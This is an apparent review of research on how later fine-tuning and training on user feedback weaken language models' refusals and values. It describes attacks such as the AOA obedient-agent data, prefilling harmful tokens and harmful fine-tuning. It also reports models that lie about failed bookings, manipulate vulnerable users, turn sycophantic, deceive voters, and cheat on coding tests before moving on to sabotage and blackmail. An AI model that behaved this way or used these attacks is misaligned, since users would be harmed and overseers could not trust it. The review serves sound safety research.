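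With more tasks, the worst case is much worse. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which the average error approaches 1, the highest value possible under their assumptions. Neighbouring tasks in these sequences differ only slightly, but the last task is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones. For a model that updates every few hours, comparing each version only with the previous one could therefore miss a large total loss. The developer also needs to compare each version with the one that testers originally approved.

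Repeating the tasks prevents this outcome. If the learner repeats T tasks in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training is at most T²/√k, provided it has completed more than T cycles. If it picks tasks at random, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where d is the number of weights and r̄ is the average number of independent directions in a task. For a model with billions of weights, that bound is usually too loose to be useful until k is also in the billions. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* improves on it with a bound that shrinks as one over the fourth root of k, whatever the number of weights. After 10,000 rounds, that factor is 0.1. These guarantees cover safety lessons taught once before release only if the developer keeps putting them back into the sequence.

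### When replay increases forgetting

Replaying a few old examples can shift forgetting from those examples to other old ones. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models with three examples, A, B and C. A and C are at right angles, so training on one does not affect the other, while B overlaps with both. The model first learns A and B, then C. Without replay, training on C causes an error on B and leaves A intact. If the developer replays B, correcting the error on B moves the weights in a direction that affects A, so the model makes an error on A instead.

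This exchange becomes harmful when A matters more than B. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues built a sequence of T tasks in which A appears in every task but the last and B in only one. Without replay, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as T grows. Replaying B during the last task keeps it constant, whatever the value of T.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying even randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. When they trained a small neural network on tasks like these, forgetting likewise rose with a few replayed examples and fell with more. On handwritten digits, replay consistently helped a network that had learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7. When the network learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying a few examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suggest that 0 and 6 look so alike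 that the difference is hard to learn from a few examples.

In linear models, replay cannot hurt if the new task causes no forgetting anyway. On average, it also cannot hurt if all the angles between the two tasks' solutions exceed 45°. Developers cannot easily check either condition for a large network, but the result is a reason to test refusals that the replay buffer leaves out. Rehearsing only a rare refusal that has started to fail could weaken common ones.

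*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget an early task even when it replays all the old data, if the noise accumulated from later tasks outweighs that task's signal. Learning the tasks with the strongest signals first can help.

These proofs show that failure is possible, but in many cases replay works well. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with two million weights learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition on three-digit numbers, one task at a time. Replaying examples that the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. The model ended up able to do all four tasks, so they were compatible.

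### The cost of remembering everything

A linear model can completely avoid forgetting if training keeps a record of every direction that earlier tasks used and never changes the weights along those directions. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that such a record can take on the order of d² bits for d weights, which would be about six billion gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. This figure applies to particular methods, and others that need less memory may exist.

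Xi Chen, Christos Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng (2022), cited by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, established lower bounds on the memory that continual learning requires. A counting argument gives some idea of why. A system that must exactly reproduce n unrelated yes-or-no decisions has to distinguish 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, which takes at least n bits in its weights and replay buffer combined. A fixed amount of memory therefore cannot perfectly preserve an unlimited list of special cases. The argument does not show that preserving refusals takes a prohibitive amount of memory, because refusals are related and one principle can cover thousands of requests.

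### Do safety-trained models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that safety training is fragile because it uses little data compared with pretraining. They treat a model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so using more of its capacity for one data set leaves less for the others.

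They consider a large pretraining set D₁, a smaller safety set D₂ and a still smaller set of new data, D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, at rates related by

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, and k is the size of D₁ relative to D₂. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the data sets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more, and call the effect elasticity.

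The proof requires D₁ to be much larger than D₂, and D₂ much larger than D₃. It also treats the data sets as independent and assumes they share the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. A bigger problem for continual learning is that the proof assumes the model trains on all three sets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Order has mattered a great deal in forgetting experiments since McCloskey and Cohen's. The theorem also covers only how fast the fit to the safety data worsens, so experiments are needed to show whether the model returns to its earlier behaviour.

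Ji and colleagues first tested what they call resistance. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three data sets. Many of the differences were small, such as 0.273 against 0.281 in one comparison on safe dialogue. A simpler explanation is that the later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier one's behaviour during fine-tuning.

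The other test was for rebound. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The pattern also appeared when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative film reviews first. These findings fit elasticity, but larger models and those with more pretraining may also learn the negative examples faster. And because those examples directly contradict the earlier training, the experiments cannot cleanly separate a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour from the effect of the new data.

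Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to separate the two. They derive a formula for how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability s that a model gives a safe answer. It contains a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current answers. In the simplest version, the rebound force is

−s·C_safe + (1 − s)·C_unsafe

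C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, and it measures how concentrated the answers are. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 0.1 if ten opening words are equally likely. When C_safe and C_unsafe are equal, the force pulls the model towards whichever kind of answer, safe or unsafe, it gives less often. The formula does not include pretraining data.

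Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Models they had trained into broad misbehaviour returned to normal after a few training steps on harmless data. Models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost them faster than models with more varied refusals, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. If these results hold up, varying the wording of safety examples would be an easy way to make refusals last longer.

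They also found that a model relearns old behaviour faster if its original training lasted longer, even when later training has brought its safety score back to the starting level. Elasticity does not explain this, because under elasticity models with the same score should respond alike. This relearning means that a few rehearsals may restore a lost refusal, but a few bad examples may also bring back misbehaviour that seemed to be gone. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly, and their formula covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data. The evidence for the rapid reversals is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

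### Large networks and live data

A linear model's gradient on a given request always points along the same line, so requests that start out unrelated stay unrelated. In a deep network, the directions change as the weights do. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning that starts out harmless will begin to damage refusals if the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards the directions that refusals depend on. This can happen even when a random update would barely affect those directions. If there were 1,000 of them in a model with a billion weights, a random update would put only about a millionth of its squared length into them. Early in training, the damage caused by the bending grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum by 16.

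Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, but the curvature has to push towards the directions that refusals depend on, and how strongly it does so will vary from task to task. In practice, a developer who identifies the sensitive directions once, before training, may be protecting the wrong ones later.

The linear theorems require a single solution that fits all the examples. Large networks have so many weights that one is likely to exist if the examples are compatible, but live data breaks this requirement whenever users reward an answer that contradicts the safety examples. Live data also breaks the assumption that tasks arrive at random, because an attacker can choose both the examples and their timing, so worst-case results are a better guide than averages.

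The proofs about sequences of tasks also assume that the data is fixed in advance, whereas a deployed model's answers change the data it learns from. If a model becomes a little more willing to help with dangerous requests, it may receive more of them, and more approval for answering them. The amount of contradictory data would then grow while the relative weight r stayed fixed, and the refusal could keep weakening even though the developer had not changed the rehearsal.

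## Experiments on how later training weakens safety training

Since 2023, researchers have directly measured how much later training weakens refusals. They take a model that refuses harmful requests, train it on harmless data and test whether it still refuses them.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Most later work builds on the experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a failure. They then trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on public sets of ordinary requests with helpful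 answers.

The failure rate rose every time. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra epochs did not always do so. Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently the most fragile, so an average over all 330 instructions understates the loss in those areas.

These data sets contain nothing harmful, but they teach the model to do what it is asked. The model may therefore refuse less because of catastrophic forgetting or because it has learned to comply, and Qi and colleagues mention both possibilities. Training on narrower tasks makes the cause less ambiguous. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the same 330 instructions to test models before and after training on chat summaries, database queries and school mathematics.

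| Year of study | Model | Harmless training data | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general requests) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general requests) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |
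| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Chat summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Chat summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | School mathematics | 1.8% | 2.9% |

Llama refused much less often after it was trained to summarise chats, while Gemma, a Google model of similar size, barely changed. Alssum and colleagues did their own safety training on Llama-2 and Mistral models, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, code and the sentiment of film reviews. Attacks on these models also succeeded more often after the fine-tuning. So harmless training can weaken refusals, but the damage ranges from negligible to severe depending on the model and the data.

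In 2023, Qi and colleagues also tried mixing refusals into the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate after training was 31.8% without refusals, 21.8% with 250 and 22.1% with 1,000, so the extra refusals did not help. They used refusals from another research group's data set because they did not have access to OpenAI's safety data.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had safety training, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety training start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they supplied the safety-trained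 model with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can suppress a harmful answer by changing only its first token. If that token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the answer becomes 500 times less likely, but the model would still write the rest once that token was in place. Ordinary safety training does little to correct this. Example answers written by people don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model gives, which soon all begin with a refusal.

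If refusals depend on a few tokens, a few training steps might remove them. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, its failure rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The probabilities of the first tokens changed the most.

They tested the explanation by protecting those tokens during later training. Their method multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2/(1 + ρ^β)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original safety-trained model, and β sets how strict the protection is. At first ρ is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has doubled a token's probability, w falls to 0.4 where β is 2 but only to 0.97 where β is 0.1, so further training changes the opening of the answer less than the rest.

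With this protection, Llama's failure rate after training on chat summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good. Performance fell more in school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The model could still learn the new tasks, so the protection did not work simply by preventing learning. This is good evidence that much of the damage happens in the opening tokens.

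The researchers also tried to train the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They trained Llama on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens then succeeded in getting a harmful response 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Later training on harmless examples weakened this model's safety less than the original's, but training on harmful examples could still undo it.

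*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens, but it relies on the 2024 work for this claim. It adds a method that trains a model to assess a request before answering. With this method, the changes from safety training spread across the assessment and are largest around the point where the model decides whether to help.

### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

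A second explanation concerns the training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes the name AOA, short for "absolutely obedient agent". In some it describes its new identity, and in others it promises obedience and then carries out a harmless request, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten. Llama's failure rate nevertheless rose from 0% to 72.1% after five epochs of training, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0% to 87.3% after ten. The researchers gave the models the same obedient-agent prompt before and after training, so the prompt alone cannot explain the change.

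An eager answer to the request about cats could begin with the same words as an eager answer to a request for malware, so training on the first can make compliance with the second more likely, even though the requests are unrelated. The experiment with protected tokens supports this. On similar data, Llama's failure rate was 8.1% with the opening protected and 79.5% without protection.

Qi and colleagues designed the AOA examples to weaken safety training, so their results don't show how often ordinary data has the same effect. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson searched ordinary data sets for harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the internal patterns they produced in the model or in their gradients. Training on these examples weakened refusals more than training on randomly chosen ones.

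This limits what a content filter can do for a developer who trains on users' conversations. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects would let all ten AOA examples through. A more useful check would measure how an example changes the model's refusals, which requires training the model or at least calculating gradients.

### Refusals that disappear and return

Some lost refusals are easy to restore. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten AOA examples for ten epochs, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. Training it for another ten epochs on ten harmful requests, paired with refusals the original model had written, raised the share to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful, so it had probably kept most of that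 knowledge.

However, the test did not measure over-refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse almost everything. The refusals that recovered had also been weakened by deliberately chosen AOA examples, and refusals weakened by ordinary data may not recover as easily.

Zheng and colleagues' other main experiment was better controlled. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other details. A model first read descriptions of 100,000 of them, then learned to answer questions about those people, and finally learned the details of 20,000 others. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original questions had fallen from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining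 data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even when the copies were taken at the end of the last stage.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it to a task. They measured much of the change in the lowest layers of the network, which process the input first. When they froze the lowest six layers of Llama during AOA training, it complied with 1.15% of harmful requests instead of 99.8%. Freezing three layers left the rate at 79.6%. They do not present freezing layers as a defence, and freezing more of them also makes it harder for a model to learn new things.

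*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that spurious forgetting and shallow safety training are the same problem. If later training disturbs only the opening tokens, a few examples should be enough to correct them. The quick recovery of Llama's refusals fits this account, but it also fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that models relearn old behaviour quickly, in either direction. Even if recovery is easy, a user who asks for malware before the repair gets the same answer whether the refusal was erased or only dormant.

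### Safety lessons taught during pretraining

How a model first learns something affects how long it retains it, even when tests show no difference at the time. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages: general web text, then a specialized subject such as music, then another subject such as chemistry. For some models, they mixed part of the music data into the first stage. All the models predicted music text about equally well after the second stage, but after the chemistry training, the models given music data in the first stage predicted music text better than the others.

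The early models had seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another comparison in which every model saw the same amount. Saving all the music for the second stage gave the best results right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best results after the later training on chemistry.

They explain this with a two-layer linear model. Features used only in music are too weak for the model to learn from general text. If a feature has strength β in the music data and music makes up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength is αβ. Once this passes a threshold, the model learns the feature, and later training on chemistry doesn't change it because chemistry doesn't use it. A model without early exposure to music has to learn it by adapting features that several subjects share, and the chemistry training overwrites them.

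The largest models in these experiments had one billion weights, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they refused harmful requests. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens and added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents. Another model wrote the comments to reflect a set of principles, or constitution. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, some at both times and some never. The researchers then trained all the models as assistants on the same 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which were about safety.

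To test how well the safety training lasted, Minder and colleagues trained each model on 60,000 chemistry examples. The attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and models that had seen the comments from the start had no clear advantage. When the researchers added 3,000 safety examples from the models' earlier training, the rate after chemistry training was again about 2% for every model.

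The results for values were different. The researchers tested values with multiple-choice questions about the constitution and with moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Every model scored worse after the chemistry training, but those that had seen the comments from the start still scored highest. They had also scored highest before it, so their advantage survived, but this doesn't show that they lost less. The scores before and after are also hard to compare precisely, because the chemistry training left the models unable to answer with a single letter and the researchers had to start each answer for them.

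Another test in the same study also separated values from refusals. The researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing, a procedure called abliteration. Refusals collapsed in every model, but the models given values early kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, possibly because the comments they had learned from early on expressed values and were not examples of refusing. This explanation would fit Feng and colleagues' theory, but neither study tested it.

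Replay worked much better here than in the 2023 experiment with Alpaca. One reason may be that Minder and colleagues replayed the original examples, while Qi and colleagues had to use a substitute. Chen, Shen and colleagues proved that when the replayed data differs from the original, some safety loss remains no matter how much is replayed. However, the studies also used different models, tests and new data, which could also explain the difference in results.

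### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All the harmless training described so far was supervised, with answers chosen in advance. Systems that learn from users often use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and several studies have found that this causes less forgetting than supervised training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many copies of a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with on-policy reinforcement learning. At similar levels of success on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on six other tests, while the supervised copies lost much of theirs, especially after training on mathematics.

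The best predictor of this loss that the researchers found was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after training, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. The divergence is a useful warning sign because developers can calculate it without any of the old data.

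The image network experiment also showed why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. The network only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. A supervised data set might label that picture 0, forcing a large change in a network that would otherwise have answered 4. Reinforcement learning usually changes the outputs less because it rewards whichever correct answer the network already tends to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the answers used in training, and a developer can get it with either method.

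Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on those questions by 11.1 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. Models also forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning if they wrote new practice answers before each epoch. Answers written only once, before training began, did not give the same protection.

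Their results support a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Across models, tasks and methods the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. In one case, a small Llama model moved further from its starting point under one kind of supervised training than under another, yet forgot less.

Neither study shows how well reinforcement learning preserves refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test them. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests but averaged the results with those from other tasks, so gains elsewhere could hide a loss of refusals. Both studies rewarded objectively correct answers, so they do not cover rewards that favour compliance with dangerous requests. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also started to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

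### From one round of training to continual learning

Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language models in these experiments had at most eight billion weights. Larger models might keep refusing after more training, or they might learn new habits from fewer examples. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of early values were greater in larger models, so results at one size may not hold at another.

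Most of the safety experiments also measured the effect of only one new round of training. Other researchers have tracked the erosion of safety training across six task orders and across five domains, but a model updated every few hours would go through hundreds of rounds in a few months. A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether small losses like Gemma's would add up over that many rounds or level off.

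Most of the tests measure whether a model refuses a fixed list of requests, which is only part of safety. In Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, models with very different scores on moral dilemmas all lost many of their refusals. A developer who tracked only attack success could not have told which models had the better values. Replaying the safety examples also largely restored the scores on values, but the return of attack success to 2% would not by itself have shown this.

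The harmless training data came from curated sets. Live conversations also contain users' reactions to the model's refusals, and training on these reactions can shift the model's values as well as make it forget its safety training.

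## Experiments on value drift in models trained on user feedback

The harmless training data in the forgetting experiments did not reward a model for dropping its refusals. In value drift, the new reward favours different behaviour, so a model can retain what it learned in safety training and still act against it. Forgetting and drift can look different in tests. A model that has forgotten its safety training should fail with all users, while one that has drifted may fail only where the new reward favours failing.

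### How a user's reply becomes a reward

Users correct a chatbot's answers far more often than they praise them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some idea of what was wrong. After the fifth turn, such corrections made up 83% of user messages.

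Jin and colleagues made training data from these conversations in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer using the user's correction, and the rewrite counts as better than the original. In the second, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a second model scores them using a summary of the user's preferences from past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.

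Training on such pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the model responds to the preference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the frozen copy. The formula doesn't account for whether the user was right to prefer y⁺.

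Ten people compared the trained versions with the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and preferred the trained versions about 73% of the time. The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on a simulated test of user satisfaction when the researchers filtered out poor rewrites, but only 2.5 without this filtering. One of the filters scores each rewrite against the user's own tastes, so it is a weak check when those tastes are the problem. The researchers trained on a fixed set of old conversations and evaluated personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not refusals.

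*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant while people use it. After each answer, a judge model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether it signals satisfaction (+1), dissatisfaction (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote is the reward. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system works out which words the assistant would have favoured with the hint and trains it to favour them without the hint. The system updates the assistant's weights after every 16 samples.

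One of Wang and colleagues' simulated users is a student who gives the model mathematics homework and doesn't want the answers to look machine-written. The student objects to bold text, numbered lists and boxed final answers, but doesn't say so in the opening message. The researchers counted the sessions needed before the model's first answer satisfied the student three times in a row. When the model served only the student, training its weights took 19.2 sessions on average, and using Mem0, a text-memory system, took 13.4. When one model also learned from a simulated teaching assistant and a teacher, training the weights was faster, taking 11.6 sessions compared with 13.6 for Mem0.

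Leaving out bold text is harmless in itself, but the student wanted it left out to hide the use of AI. The reward recorded only whether the student was satisfied. In the shared version, these updates changed the same weights that the teaching assistant used to grade homework. The experiment measured how fast the model adapted, not whether it also became more willing to help people deceive others.

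### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users approve of harmful answers. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, over repeated rounds on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. They used four settings. In the first, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or act violently. In the second, the model tried to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings if they went ahead and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users wanted the model to agree with their politics.

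Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because the same weights still produced the good advice.

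When the researchers let a model trained this way write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

The experiments also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model instead learned a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings, which was to talk users out of travelling, for instance by bringing up the weather.

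All these users were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. The 2% result is more persuasive because it requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers.

### A lower bar for everyone

A model can target particular users only if it can tell them apart from others. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model mostly can't do this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%. They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were to blame in a dispute. Reddit readers had judged half of the posters to be at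 fault.

Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters. That figure rose by three or four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of users who sought validation, and it barely changed when there were no such users. It rose almost as much for at-fault posters who asked to be told directly if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

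The model might have lost its ability to judge fault, or it might have kept the ability and sided with people anyway. Zhang and colleagues separated these using signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blameless posters the model sides with, F is the share of at-fault posters it sides with, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it sides with everyone more readily. The original model had H = 61% and F = 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 without reducing d′, so the model still separated the two groups at least as well but sided with both more readily. If only c changed by that amount in the original model, H would rise to about 77% and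 F to about 52%.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead targeted its approval at users who wanted it, much as in the earlier study. It sided with at least 96% of the posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. This reproduces targeting in a different training system but is not an exact replication. The evidence comes mainly from one small model, one family of simulated users and one kind of question.

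Training models to win an audience's approval can also lead them to deceive that audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation in the campaigns by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

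*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a chatbot in public use, reports a related problem with real ratings. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers linked this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT and decided against using predicted ratings directly as a reward.

### When narrow training spreads

A model that learns one bad behavior may also get worse in areas the training didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their experiment, in which models fine-tuned on answers containing insecure code also behaved badly in response to ordinary questions. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, so the context of the bad code seems to matter as well as the code itself.

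*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusals. A model with weakened refusals carries out harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model can produce harmful answers that nobody asked for.

The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Their own test used 240 unfinished sentences, including one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between the secure-code and insecure-code results, to exclude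 damage that any fine-tuning might cause. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, both with more than 200 billion weights.

Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping training before it appeared preserved 93% of the new skill on average, so Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of overtraining. This helps a company that fine-tunes a model once on a fixed data set. But a model that learns from its users has no natural stopping point, so its developer would have to look for warning signs of misalignment at every update.

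One explanation is that models learn personas during pretraining, and that training on bad examples strengthens the villainous ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such training amplified internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four models. Directly changing single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. This is good evidence that the features influence behaviour, though researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such wide effects.

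Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, can have the same effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated this spread from cheating to other misaligned behavior with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The model became more misaligned only in runs where it learned to cheat, as measured by tests that included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague.

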